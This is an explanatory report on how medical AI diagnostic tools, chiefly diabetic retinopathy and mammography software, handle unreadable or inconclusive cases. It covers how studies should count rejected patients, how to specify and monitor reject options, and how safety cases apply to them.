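A doctor who has a result from IDx-DR needs the top row, which gives the tool's accuracy when it answers. The bottom row gives its yield, the share of people with and without the disease whom the tool itself classified correctly. The two middle rows describe the pathway. If every rejected patient went on to an accurate eye examination, screening would find 88.0% of the disease but lead to 23 unnecessary examinations. If none did, it would find 83.2%.

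The differences are small because the program rejected only 4% of patients. In Karlsburg, where far more patients had no result, counting them lowered the program's sensitivity from about 90% to 53%.

The trial's headline figures, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, differ slightly from the top row because they come from a statistical model. The model adjusted the specificity to account for the extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes the team had recruited. The recount should be compared with the raw figures. The trial's target for sensitivity was 85%, and the team also had to show that the true value was above 75%. Scoring the rejected patients as missed would put the result below the target but still above 75%.

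Abràmoff and colleagues published their own worst case for a different group, the 40 people without a completed reference grading. They assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, which lowered the sensitivity to 80.7% and the specificity to 89.8%. The sensitivity figure implies that the program had cleared about 16 of the 40. Also counting the ten rejected patients with the disease as misses would lower the sensitivity to roughly 77%. The program is very unlikely to have been wrong about every ungraded patient, so this figure is a lower bound rather than an estimate.

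The paper's main analysis covers only people with a valid result from both the program and the reference grading. The paper calls its design "intent-to-screen", which might suggest that the results count everyone who entered screening, so readers have to check the denominators.

### Intention-to-diagnose analysis

The bottom row of the IDx-DR table is an intention-to-diagnose analysis. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this analysis counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. The usual two-by-two table gets a third row for inconclusive results, and a third column if the reference test can fail too.

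Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, compared leaving out unreadable CT scans of the heart's arteries with scoring them as errors. Only 26 of 120 eligible studies gave enough detail to calculate results both ways. Across those 26, sensitivity was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% with them scored as errors, so the share of diseased patients whom the scan failed to identify rose from about 2% to 7%. Schütz considers the lower sensitivity a more realistic estimate of how the test performs in a clinic.

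Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) disagreed in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. They reanalysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different model and compared four ways of counting.

| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
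| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

The argument for leaving out unreadable scans depends on why they are unreadable. Among people with the disease, if the chance of an unreadable scan is unrelated to what a readable one would have shown, those with readable scans are a fair sample, and leaving out the rest gives the right sensitivity. The same applies to specificity among people without the disease. In simulations with a true sensitivity of 70%, a true specificity of 90% and 10% of results unreadable, leaving out the unreadable results gave almost exactly the right values for both. Intention-to-diagnose analysis underestimated both by about 12% in relative terms.

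Leaving out people whose scans the tool could not read can distort the predictive values, such as the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. If sick people have unreadable scans more often than healthy people, excluding those scans makes the disease look rarer than it is.

The simulations assumed the condition that makes exclusion safe, so they aren't evidence that it holds in practice. The condition seems doubtful for heart scans, which are often unreadable where calcium has built up in the arteries, and for eyes with cataracts. Ma and colleagues also estimate a different quantity from Schütz, namely how accurate the test would be if every scan were readable. That helps an engineer decide whether to improve the camera or the model, but a clinic has to work with the scans it gets, including the unreadable ones.

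Intention-to-diagnose analysis scores rejected cases as if the clinic had sent home every patient with the disease and referred every healthy one. No clinic would do both, so the score is deliberately harsh and doesn't predict how the tool would perform in practice. Developers can't improve it by rejecting hard cases, but it penalizes a sensible rejection as much as a confident mistake.

Studies can avoid most of the problem by reporting results both with unread cases counted as errors and with them left out. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* does this for a test of ChatGPT on 300 growths in or near the ovary, 155 of them malignant. Its main analysis counts inconclusive answers as errors, and a second analysis leaves them out. The table also lists inconclusive answers separately from wrong ones.

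### Unreadable and uncertain results

The standard advice on inconclusive results comes from Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*. They separate invalid results, where the test did not work properly, from valid results that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. A contaminated urine sample gives an invalid result, and a fresh sample often solves the problem. A blood test result in the grey zone is valid, and repeating the test will probably give another grey-zone result.

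One example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in 747 patients. Five scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to the disease, so the researchers reported them but left them out of the accuracy figures. Another 111 scans, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. Patients with an inconclusive scan needed a doctor to look inside the bladder, just like those with a positive one. Counting the inconclusive scans as positive gave a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 83% and a 58% chance that a patient counted as positive had cancer. Leaving them out would have given 94%, 100% and 99%.

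Shinkins and colleagues also describe two summary figures. The "test yield" is the share of results included in the accuracy calculation, 85% in this example, and is much the same as coverage. "Effectiveness" is the share of all results that are correct, here 84%, compared with 99% if the inconclusive scans are ignored. They warn that readers may skip unfamiliar figures and look only at sensitivity and specificity, and that reviews that pool studies usually do the same.

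For an AI tool, a photograph that fails the quality check is an invalid result, and a readable photograph with a borderline score is a valid but inconclusive one. If the software returns the same "no result" message for both, researchers can't analyse them separately.

### Counting rejections as positive

Eye screening studies often count an ungradable image as a positive result. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* did this in Australia and justified it well by citing national guidance, which says to refer patients when the retina is not visible. The researchers also chose the rule before they analysed the data.

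Without such a referral, counting rejected cases as positive overstates the tool's sensitivity. A program that rejected everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. Its specificity of zero would reveal the problem, but the effect of a moderate number of rejections is harder to spot. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, which covers digital photography of the retina, warns that the practice may have inflated results in some studies. On average, 17.8% of images were ungradable when taken without pupil-dilating drops, and 6.1% when taken with them. One study had reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%, but the reviewers recalculated 85.7% and 86.6% from its own table. Moving ungradable images out of the positive group would not normally lower specificity, so the original study must have counted something else differently too.

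Other reviewers leave these images out. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pooled accuracy without them, on the grounds that including them could misrepresent the AI system. Excluding them is defensible for measuring the model's accuracy, but a screening service cannot tell from the pooled figure how much disease it will find.

Published figures are also hard to compare because studies use different rules. Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, list the sensitivity of many programs in one table. At least three of the studies, including one in Zambia and one in Thailand, counted an ungradable image as a reason for referral, while others defined a positive result by disease alone.

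### When nobody knows whether the rejected patients are ill

All of these recounts need a diagnosis for the rejected patients, and many studies don't have one. In the pooled eye screening studies, human graders looked at the same photographs as the AI, so a patient whose photograph was too blurred for both has neither a result nor a reference diagnosis. The Australian study excluded people if the human graders could not grade either eye, but it also ran an analysis that included all participants.

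Later screening can narrow the range. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy, 61.6% had none, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. The share with retinopathy at that screening was therefore between 10% and 38%, depending on how many of the people with ungradable images had it. Some people may also have developed retinopathy between the two screenings.

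That range covers most of the gap between 81% and 62%, the sensitivities with no follow-up in the last two rows of the table at the start of this section. A study without diagnoses for its rejected patients should report a range like this, because a single figure would depend on guessing those diagnoses.

### What STARD-AI requires, and what studies disclose

STARD is a checklist of what researchers should report about a diagnostic test. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains part of the 2015 version, encourages researchers to always report how often results were indeterminate and why. It notes that up to 40% of results are indeterminate for some tests.

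The version for AI is *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). It has 40 items. *AUDIT-AI*, a study of software for detecting AI-written text, paraphrases them in its checklist. Researchers must list their exclusion criteria in the order they applied them, for both participants and data. This matters for a study like GEMINI, where a woman could be eligible for screening but her images ineligible for the tool. Researchers must also explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, show the flow of cases in a diagram, and tabulate the tool's results against the reference diagnosis. New items cover image processing, errors, fairness, and whether researchers stored the model's outputs for later checking.

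As paraphrased, the checklist does not prescribe a counting rule, so researchers could satisfy the item on indeterminate results by stating that they excluded those results. Readers can still recount the cases themselves if the table shows how many rejected cases had the disease and how many did not.

Compliance with the older checklist was poor. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that 35% of the studies reported inconclusive and missing results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, and they suspect this was partly because reviewers judged the item differently. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* covered 114 articles published in European Radiology in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the table readers would need to recount them.

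Neither figure is specific to AI, and no systematic review seems to count how often studies of medical AI disclose unread cases. Cleland and colleagues come closest, for one disease. Most of the 81 studies they examined concentrated on sensitivity and specificity, and there was little on whether AI improved patients' health.

### How a benefit shrinks

Unread cases also reduce a tool's benefits. Suppose ordinary reading finds 100 cancers in 10,000 women, and an AI check finds 10% more among the women whose images it can read. If it can read everyone's images, it adds 10 cancers. If it can't read the images of 1,000 women, and they have 10 of the 100 cancers, it adds 9. If those 1,000 women have 30 of the cancers, it adds only 7, although the published improvement is still 10%.

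In the GEMINI results, too, the rate depends on which women are counted. The live AI check that de Vries and colleagues ran found 11 extra cancers among the 10,889 women in the evaluation, or 1.0 per 1,000. Dividing by the 12,161 women left after the IT fault and earlier exclusions gives 0.9 per 1,000, and dividing by all 17,421 who attended gives 0.6. The 0.9 figure is probably the best guide to the tool, because a hospital can repair an IT fault.

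This arithmetic assumes that women whose cases the tool did not read get the same care as before. If a service cut its staff because of the AI and these women then waited longer for a result, the study would have to subtract the harm to them from the benefit.

### Comparing tools with different reject rates

A tool that rejects more cases usually looks more accurate on the rest. Suppose two tools each screen the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

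| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| People rejected | 20 | 200 |
| Rejected people with the disease | 2 | 40 |
| Missed disease in cases read | 10 of 98 | 3 of 60 |
| False alarms in cases read | 90 of 882 | 37 of 740 |
| Sensitivity in cases read | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity in cases read | 90% | 95% |

Tool B may look better only because it did not read the difficult cases. Comparing the tools only on cases that both read would put them on equal terms, but it would not show how they handle the rest.

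If tool A produces a confidence score, researchers can compare the tools at equal coverage by making A reject its 200 least certain cases as well. If A then missed, say, 1 of 60 cancers, B's apparent advantage would have come from its higher reject rate. Even at equal coverage, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two tools may reject different people, and one rejected group may contain more disease. Researchers also cannot adjust a product that has a fixed quality check and gives only a yes or no.

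The alternative is to add up the total harm. In the units used earlier for Chow's rule, a missed disease counts as 100, a false alarm as 5 and a rejection as 2. If every rejected person attends an examination that is always right, the total is 1,490 units for tool A and 885 for tool B. If only half attend, half of the disease among the rejected people goes unfound, and the totals rise to 1,590 for tool A and 2,885 for tool B.

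In this example, B is better only if more than about 84% of rejected people attend. A clinic could not work this out from the sensitivity and specificity in the cases read.

### The minimum a study should report

- How many people attended, how many had inputs that reached the tool, and how many got a result. Each loss needs a count and a reason, with unreadable, missing and out-of-scope inputs listed separately from low-confidence answers.
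- How many retakes staff could attempt and whether they used measures such as eye drops, since the reject rate depends heavily on both.
- A table of positive, negative and rejected cases, split by whether the patient had the disease. The diagnosis should come from a test that does not rely on the rejected image. If some rejected patients have no diagnosis, the study should give the best and worst possible results.
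- Sensitivity and specificity in the cases read and again in everyone, under a counting rule that the researchers chose in advance and that matches what the clinic will do with a rejection.
- How many rejected patients reached the next step, how long it took, and how much disease it found.

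## What should the specification of a reject option contain?

The specification of a reject option is a written record of what counts as a rejection and where rejected patients go next. Without these decisions, researchers cannot count rejected patients and the clinic cannot follow them up. The developer can supply part of the specification, such as the list of compatible cameras, but the clinic has to supply the rest, including who phones a patient whose photographs failed.

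### Accepted inputs and grounds for rejection

EyeArt, one of the eight systems in the London eye screening comparison, has a clear list of accepted inputs. The US regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared version 2.2.0 for three camera models and two photographs of each eye, each covering 45 degrees and containing at least 1.69 megapixels. Software can check most of this from the image file. The clearance also limits EyeArt to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Software would need the patient's medical record to reject a good photograph of someone who already has that diagnosis.

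The FDA's summary for IDx-DR, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR* (2018), also lists what staff must not submit: black-and-white images, scanned copies, pictures of anything other than a retina, and images of poor quality. Two nurses may disagree about whether an image is of poor quality, so the specification should give the quality score below which the software rejects an image.

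Some input requirements depend on another test. EchoGo Heart Failure looks for one type of heart failure on ultrasound scans. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics (2022) reproduces, it needs a particular view of the heart, recorded without contrast agent, that shows at least one full heartbeat. The patient's heart must also pump out at least half the blood in its main chamber with each beat, which a different device normally measures. The specification therefore has to cover what happens when that measurement is missing. US rules for this class of product require developers to specify quality checks on incoming data. EchoGo gave no diagnosis in 7.3% of cases.

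The tool should reject any input that fails a listed condition. The specification also needs a rule for when the software can't check a condition, for example because an entry in the file header is blank. For readable images with a borderline score, the specification should state the range of probabilities in which the tool gives no answer. The cost-based rule described earlier can supply this range.

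The specification needs a separate rule for poor images that show obvious disease. England's *Diabetic eye screening guidance when adequate images cannot be taken* has a sensible one. If an inadequate set of images shows no retinopathy, mild retinopathy or stable treated disease, the screening software records it as ungradable. If it shows signs that need referral, the software records the referral grade. An AI tool could follow the same rule and report disease on a poor image but never give an all-clear. Blur may cause false alarms, so the developer would have to test the tool's positive results on poor images separately.

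### How often may the gate be wrong?

The specification needs a limit on how often the gate accepts unreadable images and another on how often it rejects readable ones. Suppose 500 of a service's 10,000 cases a year are unreadable. If the gate may accept at most 5% of the unreadable cases and reject at most 2% of the readable ones, it can accept up to 25 unreadable cases and reject up to 190 readable ones a year. At those limits, it rejects 665 cases in total.

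If one patient in ten has the disease, two or three of the 25 accepted patients will have it, and the tool may well report them as disease-free. A service that finds this unacceptable needs a stricter limit. Limiting only the overall reject rate would not help, because a worse gate could also reject 665 cases (300 unreadable and 365 readable) and still accept 200 unreadable ones.

IDx-DR's developer set a target that untrained staff should get four usable images from at least 80% of patients, and in the pivotal trial they did so for 96%. This is a useful test of the camera and the training, but the program itself classified images as usable or not, so a program that accepted every blurred photograph would easily meet the target.

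The limits also depend on who decides that an image is unreadable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the Danish study in which the software accepted every image, two experts agreed on gradability 89.2% of the time. Their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted an image as ungradable if either expert did. If they had required both experts to agree, they would have counted fewer ungradable images, and the software would have appeared to make fewer mistakes.

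Each limit should apply to each patient group as well as to the whole service. If a tool rejects 4% of 9,000 younger patients and 14% of 1,000 older ones, its overall reject rate is 5%, which looks acceptable. The service shouldn't reduce rejections among older patients by accepting worse images, because cataracts make many of their images unreadable. It could offer them eye drops, longer appointments or an examination instead of photographs.

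### Which missing values may the tool fill in?

For a risk score, the specification should list the fields that the software may fill in, the sources it may use and how old a value may be. The entries below are examples, and clinicians would have to set their own.

| Missing input | Permitted source | Oldest acceptable value | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The patient's own record | Does not apply | Reject |
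| Smoking status | The patient's answer | Today | Ask |
| Adult height | A measurement or the patient's answer | 10 years | Measure |
| Cholesterol ratio | A laboratory result | 1 year | Show a range or order a test |
| Lactate in a serious infection | A laboratory result | 2 hours | Order a test |
| One view in a mammogram | None | Does not apply | Send to a radiologist |

A borrowed value must also belong to the right patient, be in the right units and come from a comparable measuring method. If the developer tested the score with a particular method of filling gaps, the clinic should use the same method.

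The screen should show each filled-in value beside the score, with its source and date, and the software should save this information with the result. A doctor might see "Risk 12%, possible range 9% to 15%. Cholesterol not measured; average for age and sex used." If the software sends only "12%" to the next hospital, doctors there won't know that the cholesterol value was filled in.

A good rule for blocking a result is to calculate the score at both ends of the plausible range for the missing value. If both scores lead to the same treatment, the tool can show the range. If they lead to different treatments, it should withhold the result and ask for the measurement. (This assumes that the score only rises or only falls as the missing value increases. Otherwise the software has to check the values in between too.)

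For example, suppose a ward acts on any risk above 20%, and uses the invented lactate score from earlier:

| Plausible lactate | Risk | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4.7% to 11.9% | Show the range, which is below 20% |
| 1 to 4 | 4.7% to 50% | Withhold the result and ask for a lactate test |
| 3 to 5 | 26.9% to 73.1% | Show the range, which is above 20% |

The developer also has to define "plausible". A range that contains the true value for 95% of patients misses it for one in 20, and a wider range blocks more results. A blocked score should not stop a doctor from treating a patient who is obviously ill.

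### Separate outputs for separate problems

Each reason for rejection needs its own output and its own next step.

| Output | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | A blurred retinal photograph | Retake it now, and arrange an examination if retakes fail |
| Missing view | Three X-rays instead of four | Find or take the fourth, or send the case to a radiologist |
| Out of scope | A breast implant | Send the case to a radiologist, since a retake won't help |
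| System failure | A lost internet connection | Resubmit the same images without recalling the patient |

A readable image with an uncertain result needs a fifth output.

Some inputs are hard to classify under these definitions. A researcher told MDedge that some ungradable photographs from primary care showed an eyelid, or even the curtains. A sharp picture of a curtain is out of scope, but staff need the same advice as for a missing view, which is to photograph the retina. Developers should therefore base the message on what staff have to do next.

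EyeArt gives each eye two results, one for more than mild retinopathy and one for disease that threatens sight. Each result is negative, positive or ungradable. The tool also alerts staff at the camera if an image is poor or a required view is missing. A clinic that wants one result per patient must combine the results for the two eyes. If either eye is positive, the patient needs a referral. If one is negative and the other ungradable, the combined result has to be "incomplete", because the disease may be in the eye that the tool couldn't assess.

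Combining the reasons for referral also hides useful information. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients in Thailand (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular swelling, ungradable images or poor vision. A service that recorded only a combined figure could not tell whether it needed more eye surgeons or better photographs.

### How a rejection turns into a negative result

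A rejected patient has not been tested for the disease, so a record that shows a negative result is false. Software can create this error without anyone entering a result. For example, a database might store a rejection as a blank in a field called "retinopathy found", and another program might convert the blank to "no". If the receiving hospital's software has codes only for positive and negative, it cannot record a rejection. If the tool writes nothing to the record, last year's negative result remains the latest one on the screen.

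Worklists can cause the same harm. Suppose 200 mammograms are waiting, the software sorts them by cancer score, and a radiologist reads 60 a day. If the software treats a missing score as zero, a rejected case goes to the bottom and the radiologist reaches it on the fourth day. If 60 new cases with higher scores arrive every day, the radiologist never reaches it. In a service where low-scoring cases skip human reading, the rejected case is cleared without anyone reading it.

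To prevent this, the result field should have no default value, and the software should save a negative result only if the diagnostic model has read a complete, accepted set of images. A separate field should record whether the analysis has finished. The radiology standard for AI from IHE, which publishes standards for exchanging medical data, has one section on negative and partial results and another on the difference between results and workflow status.

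The wording of messages to staff matters too. In the 2022 version of IDx-DR, the screen shows "exam completed" after repeated attempts have failed, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022). The report still states that image quality was insufficient and that there is no diagnosis, but an assistant who sees only the first message could reasonably tell the patient that everything is done. The summary's list of outputs pairs a positive result with referral and a negative one with another screening in 12 months, but it gives no action for insufficient quality. The 2018 warnings do give one, stating that staff should immediately retest or refer any patient without a result, who may have sight-threatening disease.

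English eye screening keeps the two results separate. In its care pathway, *Diabetic eye screening (DES)*, patients whose images are ungradable in both eyes follow the branch for referable results to a slit-lamp examination. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' patient page, *Understanding your results*, lists "Photographs not clear" as a separate result with its own next step.

### How many retries?

The summaries for IDx-DR and its competitor AEYE-DS both describe six attempts before a final rejection. In the AEYE-DS trial, staff got a usable result from 99.1% of patients (Innolitics, 2022). EyeArt lets staff save a case and try again once the patient's pupils have widened.

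The IDx-DR trial shows which attempts are worth making. These are the patients who eventually got a result:

| Attempt | Share who got their result at this attempt |
|---|---|
| First | 64.7% |
| Second | 8.5% |
| Third | 3.2% |
| Fourth, the first after eye drops | 19.7% |
| Fifth | 3.4% |
| Sixth | 0.5% |

The third attempt helped few people because nothing had changed. Drops then widened the pupils of those still waiting, so the fourth attempt helped 83% of them. A specification could therefore allow one simple retake and then require staff to change something, such as the lighting, camera position or pupil size.

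Retries also give unreadable images more chances to be accepted. If a gate accepts an unreadable set of images 5% of the time, and six attempts are independent, it has a 26% chance of accepting at least one. Attempts on the same cloudy eye are not independent, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still exceed 5%. The limit on accepted unreadable images should therefore apply to each patient after all permitted attempts. Mammography needs a lower retry limit because every attempt exposes the woman to more radiation.

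### What staff do when a tool keeps rejecting images

The best-known evidence comes from eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's retinopathy software. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They report that clinics with few resources had difficulty taking images that met the model's quality thresholds. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, which nurses had often taken in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour.

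Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they saw no disease in the photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Editing is dangerous because it can make a photograph sharper or brighter by the quality check's measures without adding any information about the retina. A tool should accept images only directly from the camera and record every attempt.

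Danish staff mostly tried to improve the conditions for taking photographs. Krogh, Hentze and colleagues (2025), in *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives*, interviewed 21 people from 12 general practices that had tried AI eye screening for about four weeks. Some practices covered windows with cardboard, and some staff waited longer between photographs to let the patient's pupils widen again. Two colleagues once gave up because the camera kept reporting that the pupils were too small. Staff had little else to try because the procedure did not include eye drops.

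At one practice, five people shared the work, and one of them said two would have been enough, because each newcomer had to learn the routine from the beginning. All 21 found the screening quick and easy. But in ten of the 12 practices, an ophthalmologist was due to examine the patients afterwards anyway. A wrong rejection would matter more to staff if the screening were the patient's only test.

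Neither study measured how often staff used workarounds. But a high reject rate seems to change what staff do, judging from these studies together with the heart clinics that sent only their best scans and the Spanish doctors who overruled referrals for poor images. A specification that assumes staff will obey every rejection is unrealistic.

### Destination, deadline and person responsible

Every rejection needs a next step. The delays in this table are rough and will vary between services.

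| Destination | Delay | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat image, same visit | Minutes | A little staff time | The same problem spoils the new image |
| Repeat image, new visit | Weeks | An appointment and travel | The patient does not come |
| Human reader | Hours or days | A few minutes of a reader's time | The reader can't read the image either |
| Different test | Days or weeks | Equipment and trained staff | Few places offer it |
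| Direct referral to a specialist | Weeks or months | A specialist appointment | Unnecessary referrals delay sicker patients |

A sensible order starts with the quickest option that could solve the problem. In Thailand, the first plan was to refer every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed this plan after watching the clinics. Specialists then reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary, which spared some patients travel, lost work and worry.

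In England, a referral outcome grader makes this decision. Using the screener's notes, the grader can order new photographs, a slit-lamp examination or a hospital referral, or exclude an eye that nobody can photograph. New photographs might work if the notes show that the patient couldn't keep still, but they won't if the notes show that she has a dense cataract.

The deadline should run from rejection until the patient has a result. If it covers only sending a letter, a service can meet it while the patient waits for months. A missing blood test in a serious infection may need action within the hour, whereas an eye examination can usually wait some weeks. England's *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* has services report both their ungradable images and whether those patients get a timely consultation, so a service with a low reject rate can't hide long waits.

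One person should be responsible for closing each case, with a named deputy. The case closes when the patient has a clinical result or when a clinician records why there won't be one, for example because the patient declined. This is especially important in English eye screening, because patients with ungradable images of both eyes leave the routine programme when they go for a slit-lamp examination. If that referral gets lost, the patient won't get a routine invitation the next year, which could have exposed the mistake.

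### Reject freely or sparingly?

The argument for rejecting freely is that patients and doctors can usually see a rejection and act on it, but nobody can see a false all-clear. This matters most for autonomous tools. A service may also be able to offer rejected patients a better test than the one they missed.

However, each rejection takes up the patient's time, and some patients never come back. Experts could read about a third of the images that the software rejected in Thailand's national programme, so many of those patients would have made a needless journey. Frequent rejections also encourage staff to work around the check, which can make a strict check less safe than a looser one that staff follow.

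I find neither argument decisive without knowing what happens next.

Suppose a tool receives 100 borderline images and ten of the patients have the disease. If the tool has to classify every image, it detects the disease in seven of those ten patients. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that the follow-up examination never misses the disease.

| Rule for borderline images | Disease found if half attend follow-up | Disease found if 90% attend |
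|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 7 | 7 |
| Reject them all | 5 | 9 |
| Report disease, reject the rest | 8.5 | 9.7 |

The tool can reject freely if a reader on site can look at the image the same day, because nearly every rejected patient then gets a result. If rejected patients can only go to a hospital three hours away, rejecting every borderline image finds less disease than accepting them. The third rule, which resembles the English rule for inadequate images, finds the most disease in both columns, but it sends most of the 100 patients for follow-up and so needs as much capacity as rejecting them all.

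### When rejections exceed capacity

Suppose a service reads 10,000 cases a year and has enough staff to deal with 800 rejected ones.

| Reject rate | Rejected cases a year | Unresolved after one year | Unresolved after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 800 | 0, if nothing goes wrong | 0, if nothing goes wrong |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

At 5%, if the only reader is ill for four weeks, about 38 cases pile up, and the spare capacity clears them in roughly seven weeks. At 8%, the same absence creates a backlog of about 62 cases, which remains because new cases take up all of the reader's normal working time. At 20%, a patient who joins the queue after one year waits 18 months.

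Reject rates vary enough in practice to make this a problem. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% of images for the Thai programme. If those rates applied to patients, this service would have between 800 and 3,900 rejected cases a year. It should plan for the rate at the clinic that has the most rejects per case. The specification should state how long the queue may get before the service borrows readers, invites fewer people or returns to reading every case without the tool.

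The easiest way to clear the queue is to lower the quality threshold. If this cut the reject rate from 20% to 8%, the tool would read 1,200 more cases a year. Suppose 120 of those patients have the disease and the tool detects it in 60% of them, given such poor images. It would then detect 72 cases promptly and give 48 people a false all-clear. With the stricter threshold, all 120 may wait too long, but they stay on a list and nobody has told them that they are well.

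Loosening the reject criteria could occasionally be the lesser harm, for instance if most people on the list would never get an appointment. But the clinician responsible for safety should make that decision, because it determines which patients are put at risk, and should base it on evidence of how the tool performs on the newly accepted images. A manager who watches only the queue may conclude that the problem is solved when the queue disappears.

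When the makers of IDx-DR replaced the program's quality check for the 2022 version, they had to submit the change to the FDA, which reviewed a comparison of both versions on images from the original trial. The new check accepted more first attempts (64.9% instead of 62.7%), but fewer patients got a result in the end (95.2% instead of 96.4%). The new check finally rejected 41 people, eight of whom had the disease, while the old one rejected 31, five of whom had it. (The published trial gives 33 and ten for the old version, and the summary does not explain the difference.) A hospital that moves a quality threshold to clear a backlog is changing the same part of the product, so it needs a similar comparison first.

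## How can a reject option be tested before use and monitored afterwards?

Before a hospital uses a tool on patients, it needs good reasons to believe that the tool's reject option meets its specification. A safety case sets out those reasons. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. No check catches every bad image, so in practice "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable.

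### A safety case for one hazard

One hazard in an eye-screening program is that it reports an unreadable photograph as normal, and a patient with retinopathy goes home believing her eyes are fine. The safety case lists the ways this could happen, what prevents each one, and the evidence that the prevention works.

| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The quality check accepts a blurred photograph | A minimum quality score | A test on several hundred unreadable photographs from real patients |
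| Staff photograph the same eye twice | A check that the set shows both eyes | Tests with duplicated and swapped photographs |
| The connection fails, and last year's negative result stays on the screen | Each new examination starts as "not finished" | Tests that cut the connection at every step |
| The hospital's records system turns "no result" into "no disease" | A separate code for a rejection | Test rejections that staff follow all the way to the patient's letter |

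All four rows have to hold. A perfect quality check is no help if the records system turns its rejections into negative results.

The argument also needs a number for "acceptable", the specification's limit on accepted unreadable cases. For the service in the previous section, tightening that limit from 5% to 1% would leave at most about one false all-clear from an unreadable image every two years. Clinicians have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and knowing how often human graders make the same mistake would help them.

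A safety case covers only the use it describes. If the developer tested the program in clinics that widen patients' pupils with eye drops, a clinic without drops will send it many more dark photographs taken through narrow pupils. The evidence for the first row of the table then does not apply to that clinic, even though the program is the same.

### What the standards add

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns the machine-learning model. Its six stages cover the model's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. For a cancer screening tool, the first stage includes recording the clinical pathway and how closely a clinician checks the output. An autonomous tool will therefore need stronger evidence about its input gate than an advisory one.

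In the last stage, which is the most relevant to rejection, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and to monitor whether those assumptions still hold in use. Their example is a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. An input gate does much the same when it sends a blurred mammogram to a radiologist.

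AMLAS covers only the model, so it doesn't address failures elsewhere in the system, such as a lost appointment letter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, a companion method from the same York programme that covers the whole system. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report that teams have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. Their worked example is an object detector for a car, so a hospital would need to adapt it somewhat.

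ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of a medical device, and it applies to the whole product. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, evaluates the remaining risk, and revises all of this as reports come in from users. The standard ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. By that ranking, software that cannot store a negative result for a rejected image is better than a manual that tells staff not to enter one.

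In England, two standards divide clinical safety work between supplier and hospital. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Manufacturers have to manage clinical risks, document the product's safety and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier has to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. This division suits a reject option well, because the supplier can show that the software rejects a blurred image, but only the hospital can show that somebody then phones the patient.

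### How many unreadable cases?

The most important test runs the tool on real unreadable cases and counts how many it accepts. Even if the tool rejects all 300 cases in a test, its true error rate may be above zero. If it accepted 1% of unreadable cases, the chance of it rejecting all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and the chance would be smaller at any higher error rate. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this limit.

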